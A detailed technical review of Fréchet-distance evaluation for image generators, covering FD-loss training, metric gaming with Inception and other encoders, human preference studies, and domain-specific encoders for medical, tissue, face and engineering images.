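FDr6 makes each version look slightly better than it is because it includes the encoder used in training. Zhang and colleagues also report FDr5, which leaves that encoder out. The drop in FDr5, calculated from the table, is 20% after training on Inception, 37% on ConvNeXt, 38% on SigLIP2 and 43% on MAE, the largest of all. ConvNeXt learned from ImageNet labels, as Inception did, so labels alone don't explain why Inception's gains transfer so poorly.

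Part of the rise in FID for the SigLIP2 version could reflect a real loss of variety. Its Inception Score was 399, compared with 232 for real photographs, so the classifier was more certain about the generated images than about real ones. The generator may have been producing unusually typical examples of each class. Yang's group published precision and recall only for the versions trained on Inception or SIM, so their data can't show whether variety fell.

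After 100 passes, the Inception version's recall had risen from 0.52 to 0.67 and its precision had dropped from 0.81 to 0.76, close to the 0.66 and 0.75 for real validation photographs. Much of the fall in FID therefore came from wider variety, which is a real improvement but can't be seen in a single image.

The case against training on Inception alone is stronger for JiT, a generator that normally needs 50 steps. When limited to one step, the large model JiT-L produces noise-like pictures with an FID of 292. Training with FD-loss turned it into a working one-step generator without using the original model as a teacher. The still larger JiT-H had an FID of 1.97 and an FDr6 of 7.66 in its original 50-step form. Training it on Inception to generate in one step lowered FID to 0.72, but raised FDr6 to 10.18 and more than doubled the MAE ratio. Training on SIM, a broader target, instead gave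 almost the same FID, 0.75, and an FDr6 of 2.65.

### Scoring better than real photographs

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. About a dozen generators that predate FD-loss score lower in Yang's comparison, including RAE-XL at 1.16 and BAR-L at 1.01. Taken literally, these scores mean that the generated images resemble ImageNet more closely than its validation photographs do.

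The result is possible because a generator can match the training set's means and covariances more closely than a separate sample of photographs does. On FDr6, however, the best of the earlier generators, REPA-E, does worse than real photographs, scoring 3.04 where they score 1.

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 valid votes from 17 participants. Each trial showed two grids of nine unselected images from the same ImageNet class, and the participant chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Participants preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the originals in all three families tested. Separate trials compared three generators with real validation photographs. The largest pMF model, pMF-H, did best after training on SIM, with an FID of 0.77, but people still preferred the photographs.

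This is good evidence that an FID below 1.68 doesn't mean a generator's images look as realistic as real ones. It is weaker evidence about which encoder to train on. All the FD-loss models in the study had trained on SIM, so voters never compared the Inception version with the SigLIP2 version. The claim that modern encoders gave pMF-B better object structure than Inception did rests on the researchers' own judgment of sample images. The study also generated every model's images with the settings that gave the lowest FID, which may not be the settings that make the images look best.

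### Lower FID, worse pictures

In a stress test, Yang's group confirmed Salimans's warning against training on the Inception Score. They optimised pMF-B for Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The Inception Score rose to 660, and FID improved from the original generator's 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66. The group's early experiments repeatedly produced similar models, with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 but poor images.

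The high learning rate makes this an extreme case, but *AdvFD* reports a simpler example. It left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image, solely to lower FID. This lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible.

This kind of result has been called *Fréchet hacking*, and it also appeared in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of training the smallest JiT model on Inception, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Stopping at step 50,000 would have given a worse FID but a better CLIP score.

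Long training can also fail for reasons other than hacking. When the same researchers extended FD-loss training on SIM, FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. Inception was one of the encoders in the training target, so the generator got worse even on a measure it was being trained to improve. Unstable training explains this better than hacking does.

In a third case, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (June 2026) used a different method to train one-step generators from scratch in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*. Their method uses individual feature vectors instead of a mean and covariance. It matches generated vectors with real ones within small groups so that the total squared distance stays low, and pulls each generated vector towards its matches.

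Their generators work on compressed images, so they needed encoders that read the compressed form. They made two by distillation, training new networks to reproduce the features of Inception-v3 and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They also trained masked autoencoders from scratch, hiding different shares of each image.

| Features used in training | FID | FD-DINOv3 | FD-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compressed images compared directly) | 134.56 | 90.45 | 195.85 |
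| Distilled from Inception-v3 | 4.88 | 68.84 | 78.19 |
| Distilled from DINOv3 | 3.60 | 43.87 | 17.07 |
| MAE, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 40.87 | 25.87 |
| MAE, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 57.48 | 31.02 |

The Inception-trained generator has a better FID than the one trained on MAE features with 75% of the image hidden. But the Inception-trained generator's samples looked substantially worse to the researchers, and its CLIP distance is three times as large. CLIP was not used in training or distillation, so it provides an independent measure.

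Training on the features of MAE with 50% hidden gave the best FID, ahead of training on Inception's own features. Van Assel and colleagues attribute this to how stable the matching was. They matched the same generated images to two different groups of real ones and measured how far the targets moved. The targets moved most with the Inception features and least with the MAE ones, so each training step on Inception gave a noisier signal. The distilled network was also an imperfect copy of Inception. A linear map from its features explained only 46% of the variation in the real Inception features.

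### Drift-L or PixNerd-XL?

Encoders also disagree about generators trained without FD-loss. The pixel version of Drift-L makes an image in one pass, while PixNerd-XL has about twice as many weights and takes 100 steps. The table gives Yang's raw Fréchet distances, with FDr in brackets.

| Encoder | Validation photographs | Drift-L (pixel) | PixNerd-XL | Closer to the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
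| Inception-v3 | 1.68 | 1.43 (0.85) | 2.10 (1.25) | Drift-L |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 56.87 | 41.35 (0.73) | 68.78 (1.21) | Drift-L |
| DINOv2 | 14.19 | 89.84 (6.33) | 50.69 (3.57) | PixNerd-XL |
| MAE | 0.04 | 0.28 (6.51) | 0.15 (3.56) | PixNerd-XL |
| SigLIP2 | 0.60 | 13.39 (22.13) | 5.52 (9.12) | PixNerd-XL |
| CLIP | 5.60 | 148.46 (26.49) | 63.67 (11.36) | PixNerd-XL |
| FDr6 | 1.00 | 10.51 | 5.01 | PixNerd-XL |

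Drift-L's FID is about a third lower than PixNerd-XL's, a gap that would normally be enough to judge it the better generator. In Inception and ConvNeXt features, Drift-L's images are even closer to the training set than real photographs are. In CLIP features, however, Drift-L's distance is more than twice PixNerd-XL's.

MAE's raw distances are hundreds of times smaller than CLIP's, so they would hardly affect a plain average, a problem FDr avoids. The preference study didn't directly compare these two generators, so people haven't settled which encoders are right.

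### What FDr6 counts, and how much

The six encoders have unequal influence on FDr6, even after each distance is divided by its validation distance. For Drift-L, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for 77% of the total that is averaged. Reducing the SigLIP2 distance by 10% would lower the average by 0.37, while reducing both the Inception and ConvNeXt distances to zero would lower it by only 0.26. SigLIP2 and CLIP are also closely related, since both learned to match pictures with text.

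A geometric mean would reduce the problem, because halving any one ratio would then change the result by the same factor. The ratios in the table have geometric means of about 4.97 for Drift-L and 3.55 for PixNerd-XL. Drift-L's result is still higher, but by 40% instead of more than 100%.

The description of the encoders also needs a correction. Yang's group lists ConvNeXt-v2 as self-supervised, but that is true only of the first stage of its training. The name of the weights file shows that fine-tuning followed, and Zhang's paper lists the same model as fine-tuned on ImageNet-22K and then on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Both fine-tuning stages use labels, so two of the six encoders are ImageNet classifiers, and they are the only two that give Drift-L the better score. The split in the table looks more like one between classifiers and the other encoders than one between an old network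 and five modern ones.

FDr6 has a more serious weakness as a score for generators trained on SIM, because half of its encoders were also training targets. After such training, pMF-H has an MAE ratio of 0.35, which puts it almost three times closer to the training set than real photographs are. The same implausible result made FID suspect. Yang and colleagues say that FDr6 should not replace human evaluation, and that they ran the preference study partly to check whether their broader metric could still be gamed.

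### Encoders kept out of training

Most of the later papers address this by judging a generator with encoders not used in its training. Yang's group already reported CLIP separately for this reason. In August 2026, *AdvFD* introduced FDr3, the average of FDr over the three encoders outside SIM (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP).

| Generator | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 | FDr-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 | 3.35 | 5.98 |
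| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 | 3.33 | 6.28 |
| JiT-H with FD-loss (SIM) | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 | 10.37 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss (SIM) | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 | 5.77 |
| pMF-H with MGFlow | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 3.35 |

pMF-H trained with FD-loss is far ahead of BAR-L on FDr6, at 1.89 to 3.57, but the two are almost level under CLIP, at 5.77 and 5.98. pMF-H still has a clear lead under DINOv2 (1.74 to 3.29), so the improvement was real but smaller than FDr6 suggests. JiT-H beats both BAR-L and REPA-E on FDr6 but loses to both on FDr3.

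*AdvFD* also tries to prevent the problem during training, by adding an encoder that keeps learning. The generator is trained to reduce the distance in that encoder's feature space while the encoder is trained to increase it, as in a GAN. The encoder could increase the distance trivially by making all its features larger, so *AdvFD* rescales the features at each step so that those of real images have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. On the smallest JiT model, this rescaling lowered FID from 10.69 to 0.79. FDr3 was 6.03 with rescaling, compared with 8.45 for FD-loss.

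Inception-v3 was the best starting point for the learning encoder, ahead of SigLIP2 and MAE. Adding the same Inception branch but freezing it made every score worse. The researchers conclude that Inception is a weak target more because it is fixed than because of its design.

MGFlow, which Zhang and colleagues published in September, keeps the encoders frozen but changes how their features are modelled. FD-loss fits one Gaussian to each encoder's features, which hides any separate clusters. MGFlow also fits mixtures of 4 and 16 Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. It assigns generated images to these Gaussians in the same proportions as real images and pushes the generated features to match the real ones. The version in the table minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than a Fréchet distance.

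Its FID on pMF-H is worse than FD-loss's, but its FDr3 is 30% better. Almost all of that improvement comes from CLIP. The DINOv2 ratio fell only from 1.74 to 1.61, and the ConvNeXt ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.68. One encoder can dominate an average of three even more easily than an average of six.

An encoder kept out of training can still be closely related to one used in training. CLIP resembles SigLIP2, one of the training encoders, and in the pMF-B experiment, training on SigLIP2 lowered the CLIP ratio more than training on any other single encoder did. ConvNeXt learned from the same labels as Inception, and its first training stage resembled MAE's. Van Assel's group took more care, leaving DINOv2 out of their main comparison because it belongs to the same family as DINOv3, one of their teachers, and relying on CLIP instead.

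### When the test shapes the reference images

Text-to-image generators offer measures that don't depend on a Fréchet distance at all. GenEval checks whether an image contains the objects, numbers, colours and positions that the prompt asked for. PickScore is a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Zhang and colleagues report both for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a four-step generator from Black Forest Labs, and for one-step versions of it:

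| Version | Steps | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.794 | 21.85 |
| FD-loss (SIM) | 1 | 0.802 | 21.62 |
| MGFlow, image features only | 1 | 0.856 | 21.86 |
| MGFlow, image and text features | 1 | 0.900 | 21.98 |

The researchers had used both PickScore and GenEval to choose MGFlow's reference images, so neither provides the outside check that the ImageNet results lack. Following earlier work, they had the original generator make 24 candidates for each of 82,783 COCO captions and kept the three with the highest PickScore. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, they kept up to 100 images that had passed GenEval's test. They then trained the one-step generator to match the resulting collection and evaluated it on the same GenEval prompts. Higher scores should be expected from that procedure even if people saw no difference. A fairer test would use new prompts and a measure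 that had no role in choosing the images.

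## Do encoders trained on the target domain do better?

Stein's group left open whether their advice applies to medical images, and ImageNet's classes include neither scans nor human faces. An obvious remedy is to train the encoder on the kind of images being evaluated, and researchers have tried this for scans, tissue samples, faces and engineering designs. The results depend at least as much on the training method as on the training images.

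### Eleven encoders and five medical specialists

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested eleven encoders. Eight came from four network designs, including Inception-v3, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The other three were SwAV, DINO and a Swin Transformer, all trained on ImageNet.

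The 16 generators were all StyleGAN2 networks, four each for chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. In each group, one was trained on unaltered images and the others used ADA, APA or DiffAugment, three ways of altering images during training to compensate for a small dataset. Five specialists with medical degrees judged 20 images per generator, half of them real. They decided whether each image was real and rated its realism from 1 to 3. The rating gap is the average rating of the real images minus that of the generated ones.

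Because each encoder has its own scale, the group also reported a relative Fréchet distance (rFD). They split the real images at random into two halves and computed

rFD = FD(real, generated) / FD(first half of real, second half of real).

This resembles FDr, but needs no separate validation set. The liver results were the most damaging for the medical encoders, because RadImageNet includes about 300,000 CT scans:

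| Augmentation | Generated images taken for real | Rating gap | rFD, Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | rFD, SwAV (ImageNet) | rFD, Inception-v3 (RadImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.68 | 1.48 | 8.28 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 24% | 0.52 | 1.24 | 6.86 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 0.82 | 1.37 | 7.79 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 5.26 | 4.67 |

The specialists found DiffAugment's images the most realistic, and DiffAugment also ranked first with all seven ImageNet encoders. It ranked last with three of the four RadImageNet encoders and third with the other.

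Three radiologists ranked the chest X-ray generators after looking at 35 images from each, and every ImageNet encoder produced the same ranking as the radiologists. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 ranked the generator without augmentation first, although a thoracic radiologist had found several of its X-rays obviously distorted. However, RadImageNet contains no chest X-rays, so its encoders had not been trained on this kind of image.

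SwAV's distance correlated with the rating gap at 0.475 across all 16 generators. Woodland and colleagues call this significant, but the p-value was 0.064, above their threshold of 0.05. Their published distances give a correlation of about 0.36 for Inception-v3, and 16 generators are too few to establish that SwAV is better.

The same calculation gives about −0.29 for the RadImageNet version of Inception-v3, which looks much worse, but the correlation rises to about +0.27 without the DiffAugment generator for brain MRI. The specialists rated this generator's images as highly as real ones, while all four RadImageNet encoders gave it by far the largest distance of the brain generators. SwAV also ranked it last. Training on brain MRI had been unstable, so the generator may have lost variety. Realism ratings don't measure variety, so the large distances from the medical encoders may have been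 correct in this case.

The human results are also coarse, because each generator's score comes from only 50 judgments of generated images. DiffAugment's lead over ADA on liver CT, for example, is 17 images to 12.

Woodland's group suggests that networks trained to detect disease focus on small regions, which makes them poorly suited to evaluating a whole image. RadImageNet's images also came from a single radiology facility, so encoders trained on it may work poorly on images from other scanners and patients. Dataset size is unlikely to be the problem, because RadImageNet is slightly larger than ImageNet.

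### What a relative distance corrects

Dividing by a real-to-real distance doesn't always make encoders comparable. For the chest X-ray generator without augmentation, rFD was 12.5 with Inception-v3 and 701 with a related ImageNet network, because the second network gave an extremely small distance between the two halves of the real set. Splitting scans at random can also put neighbouring slices from one patient in both halves. The halves are then more alike than sets of scans from different patients would be, which makes the divisor too small.

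The correction worked better in *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), which compared Inception-v3 with five encoders trained on microscope images of tissue. The distance between two halves of one real collection ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, depending on the encoder. Dividing by this distance removed most of the differences in scale, but the encoders still differed in sensitivity. Between two real collections from different sources, the relative distance was 16 to 17 for Inception-v3 and two of the tissue encoders, and 7 to 8 for the other three.

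The choice of encoder also changed which of two tissue generators ranked first. PixCell-256 scored slightly better than CytoSyn with Inception-v3 (1.96 to 2.14, where lower is better), but CytoSyn scored better with all five tissue encoders. The gap was large with one of them, CONCH, where CytoSyn scored 1.42 and PixCell-256 scored 2.52. No pathologist judged the generators, so the study can't show which ranking was right.

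Two pathologists ranked altered copies of tissue images by their similarity to an original. Their ranking correlated at 0.95 with Inception-v3's distances and at 0.96 with those of each of the two tissue encoders reported. The alterations included blur, compression and changes in staining. Most encoders can probably rank these, so the test may have been too easy to reveal an advantage for the tissue encoders.

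### RadImageNet without its labels

Training with labels may have caused more trouble than training on medical scans. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) used RadioDINO, a vision transformer trained on RadImageNet without labels. The paper measured how far each brain MRI image lay from the average real image in feature space, then calculated how often a randomly chosen image from a diffusion model lay further away than a randomly chosen real one. This happened 81.9% of the time with RadioDINO, 58.2% with CLIP and 55.5% with Inception-v3, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

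RadioDINO's features were also more sensitive to changes in tumours, the part of the scan that matters most to a doctor. When the researchers altered tumours, their RadioDINO score changed 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as when they altered equally large areas of healthy tissue. A similar score based on Inception features changed about equally in both cases.

This is the best result for a radiology encoder so far, but it doesn't overturn Woodland's findings. The study had no human judges, and the real and generated scans were hard to tell apart by eye, so RadioDINO may have detected traces that no radiologist would care about. Its advantage also disappeared with a weaker generator, where CLIP reached 99.9% and RadioDINO 98.6%. Because RadioDINO is a transformer, while the RadImageNet classifiers were convolutional, training without labels may not explain the difference.

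### Realistic scans and useful scans

Medical researchers often generate images to train another network, such as one that detects a disease. Usefulness for training is a different standard from realism. Near-copies of the original training scans would look realistic but add almost no new information, while slightly blurry scans with correctly outlined tumours might improve the second network a great deal.

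In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful generated retinal images are for training classifiers. Their training set had 78,537 photographs without glaucoma serious enough for referral and 2,616 with it. They generated 75,921 more glaucoma images to balance the classes, trained two classifiers on the combined set, and tested them on real photographs. They repeated this for ten snapshots of a StyleGAN3 generator, taken at different points in its training.

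The encoders were Inception-v3, CLIP, DINOv2 and RETFound, a masked autoencoder trained on retinal images. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Since a lower distance should go with a better classifier, the ideal value is −1.

Training the encoder on retinal images made almost no difference for StyleGAN3, where τ was +0.69 with the three general encoders and +0.64 with RETFound. The ten snapshots form 45 pairs, and Inception-v3 ranked the less useful snapshot higher in 38 of them, compared with 37 for RETFound.

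Wu and colleagues don't claim to know why the worse-looking images helped more, but they suggest that later snapshots may have been less varied or contained too few difficult cases. Labelling every generated image as glaucoma may also have contributed. A classifier could learn to recognise obvious fakes separately and still learn the disease from the real photographs, whereas convincing fakes with misleading signs of glaucoma could do more harm.

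The group also tested two diffusion models, one for the same kind of photograph and one for cross-sectional scans of the retina. For these models, τ had the right sign but was weak, between −0.05 and −0.43 depending on the score. None was statistically significant, though with seven versions of each model, only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, found larger differences between encoders when they used the encoders to train generators. They fine-tuned generators with FD-loss, then used the generated scans to train a network that outlines tumours. The table gives the network's Dice score on real scans, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas divided by the sum of those areas, as a percentage.

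| Encoder used for FD-loss | Liver CT (LiTS) | Liver CT (MCT-LTDiag) | Brain MRI (BraTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Inception-v3 (RadImageNet) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| BiomedCLIP | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| MedDINOv3 | 52.3 | 64.5 | not tested |
| MM-DINOv2 | not tested | not tested | 65.5 |

MedDINOv3, trained on 3.9 million abdominal CT images, gave the best results on both liver datasets. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 did poorly here too, with worse results than using no FD-loss on two of the three datasets. Encoders trained on the closest subject matter did not always do better. On brain MRI, BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million images and captions from scientific articles, beat MM-DINOv2, which was trained on brain MRI alone.

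These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Marshall and colleagues chose the encoder for their main results by its score in this same comparison. On brain MRI, ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and rescaling the real scans, scored 68.2, better than any of the synthetic sets.

### Changing one feature of a face

Researchers can change one property of face images and measure how the Fréchet distance responds. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan edited each of 1,427 generated faces in eight ways, such as adding a hat or wrinkles. They then computed the Fréchet distance between pairs of image sets that differed only in the share of faces with one of these attributes. In a second test, they blurred real photographs one region at a time.

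| Encoder | Training | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, with labels | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, frowns, blurred eyes |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, frowns, blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| SwAV | FFHQ faces, no labels | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| FairFace | Faces, labelled by race, age and gender | Skin tone, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
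| ArcFace | Faces, labelled by identity | Skin tone, skin texture, blurred facial features | Hair length |
| CLIP | Images and captions | All the changes tested | None reported |

The two SwAV encoders give the cleanest comparison, because only their training images differ. Training on faces made the distance much more responsive to skin, but blurring the eyes still barely changed it. ArcFace did respond to blurred eyes, presumably because eyes help tell people apart. Hair length is a weak clue to identity but correlates with perceived gender, which may explain why FairFace responded to it so much more than ArcFace did.

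CLIP had no special training on faces, yet it responded to every change. This fits its good agreement with human judges on faces in Stein's study. A strong response to hats isn't always desirable, though, because most people would consider distorted eyes a worse fault. The edits were also imperfect, since changing one attribute with a generator can alter others.

Cetin and colleagues tested their face encoder against human judgements. They had trained it with DINO on 30,000 portraits balanced across six ethnic groups. In three studies, 26 participants gave 3,432 answers. The first study asked how well images from six sources matched the CelebA-HQ portraits. These ratings correlated at −0.83 with FID and −0.79 with the face encoder's distance, where −1 would be ideal, so specialised training brought no measurable benefit.

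The second study measured how photorealistic the images looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Images from PGGAN, an older GAN, averaged 1.93, compared with 4.12 for real photographs from FFHQ. But PGGAN had the smaller distance from CelebA-HQ with both encoders. Its rescaled distance was 0.83 with Inception-v3 and 0.09 with the face encoder, while FFHQ's was about 1 with each. PGGAN had trained on CelebA-HQ and matched its mix of people and poses, which lowered the face encoder's distance far more than the visible flaws raised it.

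In the third study, participants compared each portrait's nearest neighbours in the two feature spaces. For random portraits, 72% of votes went to Inception's neighbours as the more similar images. For portraits with accessories, participants also judged which neighbours showed more similar people, and 58% of votes went to the face encoder's neighbours. So the face encoder was somewhat better than Inception at finding similar people, although it was worse at finding similar images.

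### Bicycles with missing parts

In engineering design, a slightly noisy picture of a working bicycle is better than a sharp picture of one missing a pedal. *Enhancing Plausibility Evaluation for Generated Designs with Denoising Autoencoder* (Fan, Trigui and colleagues, 2024) found that FID and FD-DINOv2 reacted more to light noise than to masked or swapped parts. The paper replaced the encoder with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one, so its features need to describe the object but not the noise.

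The researchers trained one version of the encoder on 45,000 ImageNet images and another on bicycle designs. The ImageNet version separated structural faults from noise more reliably. Both versions ranked the bicycle generators in the same order, which agreed well with the researchers' own count of implausible designs. The generator EDM had the best FID, 7.84, although many of its bicycles were implausible. Changing the encoder's training task corrected the ranking, and training on bicycles instead of ImageNet images did not improve it further.

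The noise test favoured the new encoder, since the group had trained it to ignore similar noise. The comparison with human judgment was more independent, but it covered only five generators.

### Small training sets and home-made scores

Specialised collections are often small, which can leave an encoder with weak or accidental features. Cetin's training portraits showed only uncovered faces, and objects in front of a face sometimes disturbed the encoder's choice of neighbours. The researchers argue that a huge, varied dataset such as ImageNet constrains a network's features in a way that 30,000 portraits can't. MedDINOv3's success with 3.9 million images is consistent with this, but the RadImageNet classifiers had more than a million images and still did badly, so a large collection isn't enough by itself.

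Hand-designed features need no training data. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) computed the Fréchet distance on 464 standard measurements of brightness and texture. They report that this score was more stable on small datasets than one using RadImageNet features, and that it correlated with radiologists' perception of image quality. They also found the RadImageNet score better than earlier ones in some respects. Their tests included detecting scans from unfamiliar sources and converting one type of scan into another, so this doesn't directly contradict Woodland's results on realism.

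A specialised encoder also gives its users more control over the result. Woodland's group warns that researchers who train a private encoder to test their own generator are helping to design the test. Others often can't repeat the measurement or check whether the encoder agrees with experts. A team can also try several public encoders and report the most favourable result. Bhat's group, which includes staff of Turocrates.ai, used its own protocol to evaluate the company's image compression software and reported that the software did better than the alternatives.

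Reporting scores from several encoders makes this harder to do unnoticed. *Beyond Pixel Simulation* (2025) introduces a tissue generator and scores it with a "Patho-FID" based on the tissue encoder UNI2-h. It also reports ordinary FID and results from two other tissue encoders. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) applies Inception-v3 and three tissue encoders to the same images.

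An independent check also needs to use different features from the scores it is checking. Nishankar and colleagues compared their image scores with those of an automatic anomaly detector. Scores based on RadioDINO features had a correlation of 0.74 with a detector that used the same features, but only 0.14 with one that used Inception features. For scores based on Inception features, the correlation was 0.65 with the Inception detector and 0.16 with the RadioDINO detector. A team could therefore have chosen whichever detector supported the encoder it already preferred.
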